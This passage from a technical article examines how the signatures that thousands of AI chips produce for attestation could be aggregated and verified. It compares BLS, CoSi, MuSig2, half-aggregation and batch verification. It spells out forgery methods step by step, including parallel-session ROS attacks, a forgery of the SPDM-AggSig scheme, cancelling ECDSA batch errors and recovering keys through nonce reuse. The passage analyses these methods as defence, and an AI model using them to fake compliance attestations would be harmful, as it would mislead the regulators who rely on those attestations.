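SPDM can also support a separate certificate for the BLS key. It uses different labels for the certificate that identifies the hardware and for certificates that can change, so a verifier can tell them apart. TPMs offer a precedent for keys tied to firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile* (2024) covers certificates for a TPM's long-term identity keys, including "firmware-limited" ones.

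If a GPU accepts only firmware signed by its maker, only the maker can take this route. An operator or government could instead put the BLS key in the protected virtual machine on each server. The virtual machine would check the ECDSA reports from the server's eight GPUs and then sign for all of them. This needs no change to the GPUs, but an operator that broke one server's protection could vouch for eight chips at once.

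A firmware key gives weaker assurance than one in hardware. Dedicated hardware can sign with a key that the firmware can't read. Firmware that computes BLS signatures has to handle x itself, so a programming error could expose x to someone who never opens the chip. The ECDSA report also describes the firmware only at registration. An attacker who later takes over the running firmware can make it keep signing m_0 with the certified key.

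Two measures can recover some of this assurance. The chip can erase x at every restart and derive it again from fresh measurements, so different firmware gets a different key. The verifier can also ask fifty randomly chosen chips in each round for a new ECDSA report. If 500 of the 10,000 chips have been running forbidden firmware since their last restart, the sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. With only ten such chips, the chance falls to about 5% per round, so the verifier would need many rounds to find one. Neither measure would detect a takeover that leaves the startup measurements unchanged.

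### How long a chip needs to sign

BLS signing is slow on small processors, but not too slow for attestation. A SANA signature took 2.2 seconds on TyTAN, with 0.9 seconds spent hashing the message to a curve point and 1.3 multiplying that point by the secret key. SANA's signatures were in the smaller of the two groups. A chip with a short public key would sign more slowly because its signatures would be in the larger group, where a multiplication took 11.6 milliseconds on the rented server, compared with 4.7 in the smaller one.

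In *Threshold Signatures for Embedded Platforms*, Gallay, Duc and Vizár timed a threshold version of BLS, in which t devices cooperate on each signature. Signing took 0.94 + 0.4t seconds on a Nordic nRF52840, a low-power processor running at 64 megahertz. The part that grows with t probably comes from combining the devices' contributions, which a chip with its own key doesn't have to do. If so, an ordinary BLS signature would take roughly a second. A security processor running at 500 megahertz would need about an eighth of that, if it did the same work in each clock cycle.

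All the chips sign at the same time, so ten thousand chips take no longer than one. A one-second delay is negligible in an hourly round, but it matters more if the verifier wants answers before the operator has time to switch chips between states.

Gallay and colleagues also tested FROST, a threshold scheme that works on an ordinary elliptic curve without pairings. With t devices, it took 0.036 + 0.11t seconds on the same processor. Three devices took about 0.4 seconds, compared with 2.1 for BLS, but FROST devices have to exchange messages in two rounds, or in one if they prepare beforehand.

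## Multi-signatures on ordinary elliptic curves

FROST's timings suggest that chips could sign several times faster without a pairing-friendly curve. They could also stay on P-384, which is much harder to break than BLS12-381. But without pairings, either the chips have to exchange messages before signing together, or the combined signature grows with the number of chips. Anyone can forge signatures in SPDM-AggSig, a 2025 scheme that appears to avoid both problems.

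### Why the chips have to agree on something first

ECDSA signatures don't add up even when every chip signs the same message, because each chip divides by its own secret random number. Schnorr signatures avoid the division. The signer draws a secret random number k, computes the point R = kP, and hashes R together with the message to get a number c = H(R, m). It then computes s = k + cx modulo q. The signature is the pair (R, s), and the verifier accepts if

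sP = R + c·pk

A genuine signature passes because (k + cx)P = kP + c·xP. Cryptographers often call R a nonce, but "commitment" avoids confusion with the verifier's nonce.

The hash has to include R. If c depended only on the message, a forger could pick any s and compute R = sP − c·pk, and the pair would satisfy the equation. When R is in the hash, the forger has to choose R before learning c.

This protection also stops separately made signatures from summing to a valid one. Two chips that sign alone have different commitments and therefore different hashes c_1 and c_2, so their s-values sum to (k_1 + k_2) + c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2. If both chips use the same c, the sum is (k_1 + k_2) + c(x_1 + x_2), which is an ordinary Schnorr signature under apk with the commitment R_1 + R_2. Each chip therefore needs the total R = R_1 + … + R_n, or the c computed from it, before it can compute its s_i.

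In the toy cluster, the keys are 3, 5 and 7. If the chips draw 2, 4 and 9, their commitments add up to 15, or 4 modulo 11. If the hash gives c = 6, their s-values are 20, 34 and 51, which reduce to 9, 1 and 7. These add up to 17, which reduces to 6. The right side of the check is 4 + 6 × 4 = 28, which also reduces to 6.

The joint signature takes 64 bytes on a 256-bit curve and about 96 on P-384. Rogue-key attacks work against the plain sum of public keys, as they do with BLS, so the chips still need proofs of possession or hashed coefficients.

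### CoSi and its tree of witnesses

Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, scaled this method up to thousands of signers. In their system, CoSi, an authority such as a time server has a large group of independent witnesses sign each of its statements. A thief who steals the authority's key then can't use it in secret. The witnesses form a tree under a leader, and each round has four phases:

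1. **Announcement.** The leader announces the round, and the message travels down the tree.
2. **Commitment.** Each witness draws k_i, adds R_i = k_i P to the totals from the witnesses below it, and passes the result up.
3. **Challenge.** The leader hashes the grand total R with the statement to get c, and sends c down the tree.
4. **Response.** Each witness computes s_i, adds the totals from below, and passes the result up.

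A round therefore takes two trips down and up the tree. With 8,000 witnesses and simulated network delays of 200 milliseconds, a round took about two seconds. Syta and colleagues tested this method with up to 33,000 witnesses, while collecting individual signatures became impractical beyond about 256. Delays inside one building are much shorter, so a cluster of ten thousand chips could probably finish sooner.

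The example cluster would need two joint signatures, one on m_0 from the 9,990 healthy chips and one on m_1 from the six with old firmware. Each chip would have to specify its message in phase 2 so that the aggregator could keep the two totals separate. On P-384, the signatures, the hash of the old firmware's measurements and the lists of exceptions would take about 260 bytes, compared with 164 for the BLS version, which had a lower security level.

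### Forging a signature from parallel sessions

CoSi came without a security proof. *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* (Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues, 2019), co-written by CoSi's co-designer Bryan Ford, showed how to forge CoSi signatures. The attack also works on every other pairing-free two-round scheme that Drijvers and colleagues knew of.

The attacker needs the victim to take part in several signing sessions at once. An operator that runs the aggregator could open t sessions with chip 1, which answers with commitments U_1 to U_t, where U_j = u_j P. Before the chip computes any s-value, the operator adds a commitment of its own to each session. By trying different ones, it can produce many possible values of each session's hash, c_j. It looks for a combination that satisfies

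c_1 + … + c_t = c*, where c* = H(U_1 + … + U_t, m*)

and m* is a message that chip 1 has never agreed to sign. The operator then completes all the sessions, each of which looks normal to the chip, and adds up the answers:

s_1 + … + s_t = (u_1 + … + u_t) + (c_1 + … + c_t) x_1 = (u_1 + … + u_t) + c* x_1

This is chip 1's signature on m*.

Finding the combination gets easier as the number of sessions grows. The attack uses David Wagner's algorithm, which solves the problem one group of digits at a time. Blockstream's *Insecure Shortcuts in MuSig* gives an example with four lists of possible values. The attacker combines the lists in pairs, keeps only the sums whose last 86 bits are correct, and then looks for a full match between the two resulting lists.

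Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues, in *On the (in)security of ROS*, removed the need for this search in 2021. (ROS is the system of equations that the attacker has to solve.) The operator prepares just two possible hashes for each session, c_j and c_j', and gives the session the weight

w_j = 2^j / (c_j' − c_j), with j counting from 0

Switching session j from c_j to c_j' now raises the weighted sum of the hashes by exactly 2^j. Every number modulo q is a sum of different powers of two, so the operator can reach any target c* by switching the right sessions. The operator uses the same weights to compute the target's commitment and the final s-value. On a 256-bit curve, this takes 256 sessions and almost no computation. Joux, Loss and Santato (2025) reduced the number of sessions further.

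| Source | Parallel sessions | Work for one forgery on a 256-bit curve |
|---|---|---|
| Drijvers and colleagues | 15 | 2^62 steps |
| Drijvers and colleagues | 127 | 2^45 steps |
| Benhamouda and colleagues | 128 | about 2^32 steps |
| Benhamouda and colleagues | 256 | seconds |
| Joux and colleagues | 192 | seconds |

The figures from 2021 and 2025 are for blind Schnorr signatures, a related scheme in which the signer doesn't see the message. Benhamouda and colleagues show that their attack also works on CoSi. Joux and colleagues' formula implies that an attack on P-384 would need about 280 sessions.

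In a cluster, the attack works even if the chip's reports are accurate. A chip with old firmware could report that firmware in all 280 sessions, in answer to nonces that the operator made up, and the operator could still turn its answers into a share of a joint signature on m_0. The simplest defence is firmware that doesn't open a second session until it has finished or abandoned the first. Benhamouda and colleagues suggest the same restriction for blind signatures. It wouldn't interfere with a chip that attests once an hour, but the security of every report would depend on that one rule.

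Drijvers and colleagues proposed a replacement, mBCJ, with a security proof. According to their abstract, 16,384 signers can produce a signature in about two seconds. The signature is 160 bytes instead of 64, and mBCJ needs about 20% more bandwidth and 75% more computation.

### MuSig2

Some older schemes prevent the attack by adding a third round, in which every signer sends a hash of its commitment before seeing anyone else's. *MuSig2*, by Nick, Ruffing and Seurin, prevents it in two rounds and still produces ordinary Schnorr signatures.

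Each chip sends two commitments, k_i' P and k_i'' P. The aggregator adds up the first commitments to get R' and the second ones to get R''. Everyone then computes

b = H(apk, R', R'', m)

R = R' + bR''

c = H(apk, R, m)

and chip i answers with s_i = k_i' + b k_i'' + c t_i x_i. The number t_i is a hashed coefficient that protects against rogue keys.

If the operator now changes its own commitment in one session, b changes, and so does the chip's effective commitment, k_i' P + b k_i'' P. The target c* depends on the sum of these commitments, so it changes whenever the operator tries a new value. A single commitment multiplied by b wouldn't be enough, because the operator could divide b out.

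The proof needs a somewhat stronger assumption than the hardness of discrete logarithms. It covers the two-commitment version only if the attacker is limited to certain algebraic operations, and without that limit it requires four commitments.

MuSig2 is already in use. Its specification, *MuSig2 for BIP340-compatible Multi-Signatures* (Nick, Ruffing and Jin, 2022), has the status "Deployed", and *Nested MuSig2* (2026) describes the scheme as increasingly common in Bitcoin applications. *Nested MuSig2* also proposes a version in which a participant's key can itself be a combined MuSig2 key, so a rack of chips could take part as a single signer.

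*DahLIAS* (Nick, 2025) describes an interactive aggregate signature for chips that sign different messages. On Bitcoin's curve, it takes 64 bytes however many chips sign. Including serial numbers or logs in the reports would no longer make the signature larger, though the verifier would still need every message.

### When one chip in ten thousand drops out

With BLS, the aggregator leaves a failed chip out of the sum. In a two-round scheme, this works only if the chip fails before its commitment enters R. If it fails later, the other chips have already received a c that depends on its commitment, and without its answer, theirs don't add up to a valid signature. In CoSi's basic version, the leader removes the missing witness and starts the round again.

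If each chip has one chance in ten thousand of failing between its two messages, all ten thousand finish only 37% of the time, so a round would need 2.7 attempts on average. An operator could also cause restarts deliberately to gain time. A designer could divide the cluster into a hundred groups of a hundred chips so that a failure restarts only one group, but the signatures would then take 9,600 bytes on P-384 instead of 96.

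Every restart needs fresh random numbers. If a chip uses the same k in two attempts with different values of c, its answers satisfy

s − s' = (c − c')x

and whoever sees both can solve for the secret key. An untrusted aggregator could fake a failure for this purpose. The danger is real for EdDSA, the Schnorr-type scheme among SPDM's options, because it normally derives k from the secret key and the message. A restart on the same m_0 would then repeat k. In MuSig2, the second commitment adds another unknown to the equation, but *A Practical Attack Against Limited MuSig2 Nonce Reuse* warns that reusing commitments even once is unsafe.

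With MuSig2, chips can send their commitments before the verifier publishes its nonce, so only one exchange remains afterwards. This shortens the time in which an operator could switch chips between states. But each chip has to store its secret numbers safely and delete them after one use. A chip can still fail before it answers, and removing it changes the hashed coefficients of all the other chips.

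Syta and colleagues considered a way to avoid restarts. The verifier could subtract the missing chip's commitment and key:

sP = (R − R_i) + c(apk − pk_i)

This is safe only if the aggregator fixed R_i before it learned c. Syta and colleagues therefore put all the commitments into a hash tree and include the tree's root in the hash that produces c. For each missing chip, the aggregator sends R_i and the 14 hashes that connect it to the root, which take about 720 bytes in total on P-384.

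They don't prove this variant secure, and an operator that has extracted 384 chips' keys can break it. Let K be the sum of the honest chips' keys. The operator subtracts 2^j K from the commitment of extracted chip j, for each j from 0 to 383. Once it knows c, it keeps extracted chip j if the 2^j digit of c in binary is 1, and reports the other extracted chips as missing. The remaining commitments contribute −cK, which cancels the honest chips' keys in the check. About 190 chips would appear missing, so a strict limit on missing chips would block this version of the attack.

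For very unreliable networks, Syta and colleagues recommend considering BLS instead. BLS needs only one trip through the tree, so no signer can drop out halfway through.

### Half-aggregation

Chips can avoid interaction on ordinary curves if the verifier accepts a larger result. In half-aggregation, each chip makes a normal Schnorr signature (R_i, s_i) on its own, and the message can differ from chip to chip. The aggregator combines the s-values but keeps every R_i:

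s = z_1 s_1 + … + z_n s_n

The weights z_i come from a hash of all the commitments, keys and messages. The verifier accepts if

sP = z_1 (R_1 + c_1 pk_1) + … + z_n (R_n + c_n pk_n)

This resembles batch verification, except that the aggregator has already added up the s-values. A compressed commitment takes 49 bytes on P-384, so ten thousand signatures shrink from 970,000 bytes to about 490,000. If a chip drops out, the aggregator omits its signature and the other chips don't have to do anything.

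An unweighted sum would be unsafe. An operator that knows chip 2's secret key could pick R_1 = k_1 P, compute c_1, and then set R_2 = kP − c_1 pk_1. Chip 1's key cancels, and the right side becomes (k_1 + k + c_2 x_2)P. The operator knows all three numbers, so it can produce s without chip 1. With weights, changing R_2 also changes z_1 and z_2, so the cancellation fails.

The aggregator can't replace the commitments with their sum, because the verifier needs each R_i to recompute c_i. Shrinking the result further would require removing R_i from the hash, as SPDM-AggSig does.

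### SPDM-AggSig and how to forge its signatures

*Secure and Scalable Device Attestation Protocol with Aggregate Signature*, a 2025 paper from Inha University in South Korea, adds group attestation to SPDM. A group leader collects signatures from the other devices and combines them into one constant-size signature, without pairings or a shared commitment. The requester, acting as verifier, then checks the combined signature. Short "chainless" certificates from the manufacturer replace the usual certificate chains.

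The tests ran on a desktop computer with up to 1,000 simulated devices. On P-384 with 1,000 devices, the paper reports 84.18% less computation and 96.22% less communication than standard SPDM. The reduction in communication comes mainly from the certificates, since the baseline sends three 600-byte certificates per device. A verifier that stores certificates in a registry gets much of that reduction without a new signature scheme. The data sent to the requester still grows with the number of devices, because it includes one certificate point for each.

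In the scheme, the manufacturer has a secret key y and a public key Y = yP. A device's certificate consists of a point A = aP and a number d = a + yh, where h = H_0(ID, pk, A). The device keeps d secret and signs a message m by drawing a random r and computing

σ_1 = rP

σ_2 = r + de + x, where e = H_1(m, ID, pk, A)

The requester accepts if

σ_2 P = σ_1 + eA + heY + pk

Neither hash includes σ_1. A forger can therefore choose any message, compute h and e from public values, pick σ_2 at random, and set

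σ_1 = σ_2 P − eA − heY − pk

Putting this σ_1 into the requester's equation gives σ_2 P on both sides. The forger never uses x, d or y.

A small example shows the same thing. If A = 6, Y = 2, pk = 3, h = 5 and e = 4, a forger who picks σ_2 = 8 computes σ_1 = 8 − 24 − 40 − 3 = −59, which is 7 modulo 11. The right side of the check is then 7 + 24 + 40 + 3 = 74, which is 8 modulo 11, as required.

The aggregate falls in the same way. The forger picks one σ_2 for the whole group and subtracts the sums of the public terms:

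σ_1 = σ_2 P − (e_1 A_1 + … + e_n A_n) − (h_1 e_1 + … + h_n e_n)Y − (pk_1 + … + pk_n)

An operator could use this forgery to attest ten thousand chips that are all switched off. Proofs of possession wouldn't prevent it, because it works with genuine keys.

The certificate check has the same flaw. To keep d secret, a device adds a random number u to it and sends D = d + u along with A and the point B = A + uP. The requester checks that DP = B + hY, but h doesn't depend on B, so anyone can pass the check by choosing D at random and computing B = DP − hY. The manufacturer then appears to have certified a key it has never seen.

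The paper's security proof misses this because it assumes that a forger fixes σ_1 in advance. The proof runs the forger twice with the same random choices but different answers from H_0, h and ĥ. It assumes that r stays the same, subtracts one forgery from the other, and computes the manufacturer's secret key as

y = (σ_2 − σ̂_2) / (e(h − ĥ))

In a normal Schnorr security proof, the forger has to put its commitment into the hash before it gets the output, so the commitment is the same in both runs. The forger described above picks σ_2 first and computes σ_1 only after it knows h. In the second run, σ_2 stays the same and σ_1 changes, so the numerator is zero and the formula gives y = 0 instead of the manufacturer's key. The article's page has no correction notice.

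Including σ_1 in H_1 would stop this forgery, but the requester would then need every device's σ_1 to recompute the hashes, so the signature would grow with the group, as in half-aggregation. The paper lists this growth as a disadvantage of an earlier scheme, Q-CBAS, whose aggregate contains one number and one point per device. The devices could keep the signature small by agreeing on the sum of their σ_1 values before signing, but they would then need two rounds and have to handle drop-outs and parallel sessions.

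## Batch verification, and finding the invalid signature when a check fails

Batch verification works with the ECDSA signatures that AI chips already produce. The verifier receives every signature, combines the verification equations into one, and checks it. The messages can differ, so each chip's report can still include its serial number and its own random values.

### Why plain addition is unsafe

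A signature check compares two curve points. For signature i, the error E_i is the difference between these points, which is O if the signature is valid and nonzero otherwise. Adding the equations only tests whether the errors sum to O. Bellare, Garay and Rabin (1998), in *Fast Batch Verification for Modular Exponentiation and Digital Signatures*, point out that two opposite errors, +α and −α, pass this test. In the toy cluster, the first two chips' errors cancelled this way.

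With BLS signatures and proofs of possession, a valid total proves that every listed chip signed its message, even if errors in some individual signatures have cancelled out. Bellare and colleagues call this weaker kind of check "screening". It shows that a signer approved a message, but not that the particular string received is a valid signature.

Plain addition of ECDSA equations doesn't even provide screening. To check one ECDSA signature (r_i, s_i), the verifier computes u_i = h_i / s_i and v_i = r_i / s_i, where h_i is the hash of the message. It then computes the point

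R_i = u_i P + v_i pk_i

and accepts if the first coordinate of R_i is r_i. A batch check adds up both sides of this equation for all the signatures.

Bernstein, Doumen and colleagues found an attack on such sums (*Faster batch forgery identification*, 2012). Karati, Das and Roychoudhury describe it in detail (*Randomized Batch Verification of Standard ECDSA Signatures*, 2014). Suppose an operator has extracted chip 1's secret key x_1 and wants to forge a report from chip 2.

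1. It picks random numbers k and s_2 and computes R_2 = kP. This fixes r_2, u_2 and v_2.
2. It sets R_1 = v_2 pk_2, which fixes r_1.
3. It computes s_1 = (h_1 + r_1 x_1) / (k − u_2).

The left sides add up to kP + v_2 pk_2. On the right, chip 1's terms add up to (k − u_2)P and chip 2's to u_2 P + v_2 pk_2, so the total is the same. Both signatures would fail if the verifier checked them separately.

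The same algebra works for any number of victims, because the operator can put the sum of all their v_i pk_i terms into R_1. An operator with one extracted key could therefore attest all ten thousand chips.

### The small-exponent test

Bellare and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each equation by its own random factor before adding. Once it has all the signatures, the verifier picks a random 128-bit number z_i for each one. The batch then passes only if

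z_1 E_1 + … + z_n E_n = O

Suppose signature 1 is invalid, so E_1 is not O. Whatever the other factors are, exactly one value of z_1 modulo q makes the sum O. The verifier picks z_1 at random from 2^128 values, so a batch with an invalid signature passes with probability at most 2^−128. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the batch, the number of invalid signatures or the attacker's computing power. Bellare and colleagues thought 60-bit factors would be enough in practice.

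In that toy example, the three chips sent 3, 7 and 6 instead of 1, 9 and 6, and H(m) is 4. With the factors 2, 3 and 5, the weighted signatures add up to 57, which is 2 modulo 11. The weighted public keys add up to 56, which is 1 modulo 11. The left side of the check is 2^2 = 4 and the right side is 2^4 = 16, so the batch fails.

Short factors keep the extra work small. For large batches, Bellare and colleagues propose a faster bucket test. It randomly assigns the equations to groups, adds up each group, applies the small-exponent test to the totals, and repeats the process a few times. For 5,000 equations with 1,024-bit numbers and an error limit of 2^−60, checking each equation separately took a million multiplications, the small-exponent test took 150,000, and the bucket test took 56,000.

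An operator that knew the factors in advance could choose errors that cancel. Software can avoid needing a random number generator by deriving the factors from a hash of the whole batch, but the hash has to cover every part of each signature. The ed25519-dalek programming library includes the s-values in the hash for this reason, according to its source notes on docs.rs. Without them, someone could compute the factors z_1 and z_2, add z_2 to the first s-value and subtract z_1 from the second. The weighted changes, z_1 z_2 and −z_2 z_1, cancel, so two invalid signatures would pass.

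### Gains for Ed25519 and BLS

Ed25519 is the most common form of EdDSA, one of SPDM's signature options. Its signatures contain the whole point R, which makes them easy to batch. In 2012, its designers reported that checking 64 signatures as a batch was about 52% faster than checking them separately.

Faster processors have made this gain less important. In *High-Throughput EdDSA Verification on Intel Processors with Advanced Vector Extensions*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran four separate checks side by side. One processor core completed 48,182 of the main calculations per second, a rate at which ten thousand signatures take about 0.2 seconds. Eight cores completed 379,251 per second. Separate checks also avoid the main drawback of batching, because each signature gets its own result.

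For BLS signatures on one common message, the weighted check is

e(P, z_1 σ_1 + … + z_n σ_n) = e(z_1 pk_1 + … + z_n pk_n, H(m))

A weighted batch needs two pairings instead of 2n, but it also needs 2n short multiplications. Timings from the SANA experiments suggest that ten thousand separate checks would take about 153 seconds and a weighted batch about 80 seconds, or less if the multiplications share their doublings. Both estimates would be higher on BLS12-381. An aggregator that only needs a valid total can skip the weighting factors and check the plain sum.

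### The missing coordinate in ECDSA

An ECDSA signature includes r_i, the x-coordinate of the point R_i, but not the y-coordinate. R_i and −R_i have the same x-coordinate, so a verifier adding up the points can't determine from r_i which one to use. A batch of n signatures has 2^n possible combinations.

*New Algorithms for Batch Verification of Standard ECDSA Signatures* (Karati, Das and colleagues, 2014) presents algebraic methods that treat the second coordinates as unknowns and eliminate them. These methods are practical only for batches of up to about eight signatures. It is simpler to send one extra bit with each signature to indicate the right point.

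On P-384, with eight signatures from eight different signers, batch verification with the hint bit was 1.72 times as fast as separate checks. The best method without the bit was 1.60 times as fast. The theoretical limit for this approach was 1.78, because each public key still needs its own full-length multiplication. If one signer had made all eight signatures, batch verification with the bit would have been 7.01 times as fast.

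These figures leave out the random factors needed to make the batch safe. For seven signatures by one signer on P-384 without hint bits, 128-bit factors cut the speed-up from 5.76 times to 2.38 times. Karati and colleagues give no figures for different signers with random factors, because the extra work affects that case so severely.

Batching helps more with ten thousand signatures, because the multiplications can share their doublings. With simple methods, a separate check on P-384 takes roughly 670 doublings and additions. A large batch with 128-bit factors takes about 256 additions per signature, plus 384 doublings for the whole batch. The batch would be about 2.6 times as fast as separate checks, and bucket methods could make it faster.

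The operator's aggregator could add the hint bits after the chips sign, since checking a signature individually yields the whole point R_i. For ten thousand signatures, the bits take up 1,250 bytes. The verifier doesn't have to trust them, since a wrong bit makes the batch fail.

Another approach is to have a powerful machine check the signatures and produce a short mathematical proof that it did so correctly. AlphaGalileo's *Scalable Batch Verification of ECDSA for Blockchain Using IVC* (2026) describes BEATS, a system of this kind from Shandong University that builds its proof step by step as signatures arrive. According to AlphaGalileo, the verifier was 21 to 174 times faster than when checking signatures one by one, depending on batch size, though generating the proof still takes time.

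### When single and batch checks disagree

The small-exponent test needs a group with a prime number of elements. P-384 meets this condition, but the Ed25519 curve has 8q points, including a few of order 2, 4 or 8. A signer can add a point T of order 2 to R and complete the signature as usual. The standard single check then fails because its two sides differ by T. In a batch, the error is z_i T, which is O whenever z_i is even, so a batch containing this signature passes about half the time.

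*On cofactored verification of EdDSA signatures* (Cinal and Sobolewski, 2025) recommends multiplying both sides of every check by the cofactor (8 for this curve). This turns T into O, so single and batch checks agree. The official standards give this version of the equation but say that it is "sufficient, but not required" to check the stricter one, and many programmers have treated this as a free choice. Cinal and Sobolewski found that OpenSSL, one of the most widely used cryptographic libraries, uses the stricter check for Ed25519 but the cofactored check for the related scheme Ed448. *Taming the many EdDSAs* (Chalkias, Garillot and Nikolaenko, 2020) tested popular libraries and found that most didn't comply with the latest recommendations at the time.

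Two governments could therefore receive the same bytes and reach different verdicts, and each could cite a standard that supports its verdict. An operator would need a chip's secret key to cause this, because the signature's hash covers the altered R. The operator could use each extracted key to create a dispute about one chip.

With ECDSA and hint bits, an operator can make batch and individual verification disagree without any secret key. If (r, s) is a valid signature, so is (r, −s), because changing the sign of s turns R into −R, which has the same first coordinate. But the old hint bit now indicates the wrong point, so the batch fails even though every signature in it passes alone.

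Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, had a similar mismatch. Tor Project's *TROVE-2021-007* (2021) describes Ed25519 signatures that failed in a batch but passed individually. Tor's software assumed that this couldn't happen, so an attacker could crash its servers remotely. Suckevicz's *CVE-2021-38385 tor* (2021) records that the developers fixed the problem by turning batch verification off. Verifiers of AI chips could keep the faster batch check if they agreed beforehand on one exact equation for single signatures and made the batch check compatible with it. Whenever a batch failed, the single check would decide.

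### Searching a failed batch

In the example cluster, 9,997 signatures arrive and one of them is invalid. The batch check fails and shows only that at least one signature is bad. Binary splitting finds it:

1. Split the failed batch into two halves and check each one.
2. Accept every signature in a half that passes.
3. Split each half that fails, and continue until the failed batches contain one signature each.

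For k invalid signatures among n, this takes at most about

1 + 2(k − 1 + k·log2(n/k))

checks. The first check covers the whole batch. In the worst case, the invalid signatures are spread out evenly, so the search needs 2(k − 1) checks to separate them into k batches of about n/k signatures. Each of these batches then takes log2(n/k) more splits, with two checks per split. For one invalid signature among 10,000, the formula gives about 28 checks, and for ten it gives about 220.

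Most of these checks are small. To find one invalid signature, the verifier processes 10,000 signatures at the first split, 5,000 at the second, 2,500 at the third, and so on. That adds up to about 20,000, or twice the original batch. The verifier can halve this work by keeping the weighted sum of the errors. It then computes the sum for the left half and subtracts it from the total to get the sum for the right half. One of the programs Bernstein and colleagues published with their paper uses this shortcut.

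Verifying a small batch can take more computation than checking each signature separately if the batch contains an invalid signature. In Bernstein and colleagues' example with eight signatures, a successful batch check took about a third as many additions as separate checks. If any signature was invalid and the program then checked all eight individually, the total was about a third higher than with separate checks alone.

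Splitting also stops being useful when many signatures are invalid. With 1,250 invalid signatures among 10,000, the formula gives 9,999 checks. An operator could send random bytes instead of signatures for many chips to slow the verifier down. The verifier can stop searching once it finds more invalid signatures than it allows in a round.

A second sum can sometimes identify the invalid signature without splitting the batch. Let V be the weighted sum of the errors, and let W be the same sum with each error also multiplied by the chip's number. If only chip j's signature is invalid, W = jV. In the toy cluster, if the third chip sends 9 instead of 6, its error is 3. With every z_i set to 1 for simplicity, V is 3 and W is 3 × 3 = 9, which points to chip 3. In a real cluster, the verifier compares W with V, 2V, 3V, up to 10,000V. If none of them match, more than one signature is invalid and the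 verifier has to split the batch.

*Identification of Multiple Invalid Signatures in Pairing-based Batched Signatures* (Matt, 2009) also cuts branches from the splitting search, so the average number of pairing products grows in proportion to the number of invalid signatures, k. Earlier splitting methods needed a further factor of log2(n/k) + 1, where n is the batch size. That factor is about 11 for ten invalid signatures among ten thousand.

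### Aggregates that survive a few invalid signatures

All these searches need the individual signatures, so a verifier that holds only a 96-byte aggregate cannot run them. An aggregator that kept the signatures can split the batch, find the invalid one, and leave it out of the sum.

The verifier can do slightly better if the aggregator listed a chip as having signed but left its signature out. It can try subtracting each chip's public key from apk separately until the check passes. For one missing signature, this takes at most 10,000 attempts, but for ten there are about 10^33 combinations to try.

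Group testing, which finds a few defective items by testing them in pools, offers a way around this. In binary splitting, the choice of each pool depends on earlier results. Other methods fix all the pools beforehand. *Codes Identifying Bad Signatures in Batches* (Pastuszak, Pieprzyk and Seberry, 2000) develops one such method for signatures, called identification codes. An aggregator can compute the sum for each fixed pool without knowing which signatures are invalid, and send those sums instead of a single total.

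Hartung, Kaidel and colleagues (2016), in *Fault-Tolerant Aggregate Signatures*, used this idea to build aggregates that tolerate up to d invalid signatures. They assign signatures to pools using a cover-free family, a pattern in which no d signatures together cover all the pools of another signature. Every valid signature is therefore in at least one pool with no invalid signatures, and that pool's check passes.

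For d = 1, sixteen pools are enough for ten thousand chips. Each chip's signature goes into a different set of eight pools, and there are 12,870 such sets. If one signature is invalid, its eight pools fail and the other eight pass. Every other signature is in at least one pool that passes, so the verifier can identify the invalid one.

For d = 10, a suitable pattern has 21 rows of 23 pools. Each chip gets a different one of the 23^3 = 12,167 polynomials f of degree at most 2 modulo 23, and joins pool number f(x) in row x. Two different polynomials agree for at most two values of x, so two chips share at most two pools. Ten invalid signatures can therefore make at most 20 of a valid chip's 21 pools fail.

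| What the verifier receives | Signature data for 10,000 BLS signatures | Checks to find one invalid signature | Checks to find ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures, with binary splitting | 960,000 bytes | about 28 | about 220 |
| Ordinary aggregate | 96 bytes | impossible | impossible |
| Fault-tolerant aggregate, d = 1 | 1,536 bytes | 16 | no guarantee |
| Fault-tolerant aggregate, d = 10 | 46,368 bytes | 483 | 483 |

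The additional sums also let someone interested in only one chip check a single pool, as Hartung and colleagues note. In the d = 10 pattern, a pool contains about 435 chips. The pattern's size depends on the number of signatures, which is a problem for a log that keeps growing. *Nested Cover-Free Families for Unbounded Fault-Tolerant Aggregate Signatures* (2022) develops patterns that can expand, but a cluster with a fixed registry doesn't need them.

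In most clusters, it is more efficient for the aggregator to check signatures before adding them, because leaving out an invalid one takes only the two bytes that list its chip as missing. Fault tolerance is more useful when the aggregator is too slow to check them before the deadline. It doesn't protect against a dishonest operator, which can alter one bit in each of the 483 sums and make them all fail.

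## What an aggregate reveals about which chips failed

A valid aggregate proves that the listed chips signed. The information the aggregator sends with the signature determines what the verifier learns about the other chips.

### From one bit to the state of every chip

*LIghtweight Swarm Attestation* (Carpent, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2017) describes a scale for how much a verifier learns about a swarm, which is a group of small connected devices. The scale is called the quality of swarm attestation. At the binary level, the verifier gets a single bit showing whether every device passed. At the intermediate level, it gets a little more, such as the number of devices that passed. At the list level, it gets the identifiers of those devices, and at the full level, it also gets a map of how they are connected.

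The binary level is almost useless for a large cluster. If each chip has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, all ten thousand pass in only about one round in 22,000. The run would nearly always fail, and the verifier couldn't tell ten failed chips from ten thousand. Carpent and colleagues suggest starting with a binary run and repeating it with more detail if it fails. But an operator under inspection could use the time between runs to put approved firmware back on its deviating chips, so the verifier should get the details from the same round.

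In *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015), each device sends up the tree the number of devices below it that passed attestation and the number that took part. The verifier accepts only if both totals cover the whole swarm. In an optional extension, each device adds the identifiers of any neighbours that failed. SANA provides more than a list of deviating devices, because it gives each one's measured configuration as well as its key.

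One of the two protocols by Carpent and colleagues, LISA-α, also has a category for devices that don't reply. The verifier starts with every device in a "no reply" set, moves each one to "passed" or "failed" when its authentic report arrives, and discards reports that don't verify. In the example cluster, it would list 9,990 chips as passed, six as failed and four as "no reply", because the chip with the invalid signature would stay with the three silent ones. In the other protocol, LISA-s, a device with the wrong software can't produce an authentic report, so the verifier can't distinguish it from a silent one.

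### The cost of naming ten chips

There are about 2.7 × 10^33 ways to choose ten chips from 10,000. A code that can identify any such set needs at least the base-2 logarithm of that number, about 111 bits, or 14 bytes.

| What the verifier learns | Answer in the example cluster | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all chips passed | No | 1 bit |
| How many passed | 9,990 | 14 bits |
| Which ones failed | Ten chip numbers | 111 bits |
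| How each of them failed | Six deviating, three silent, one invalid | 121 bits |
| How the chips are connected | Each chip's parent in the tree | about 16,600 bytes |

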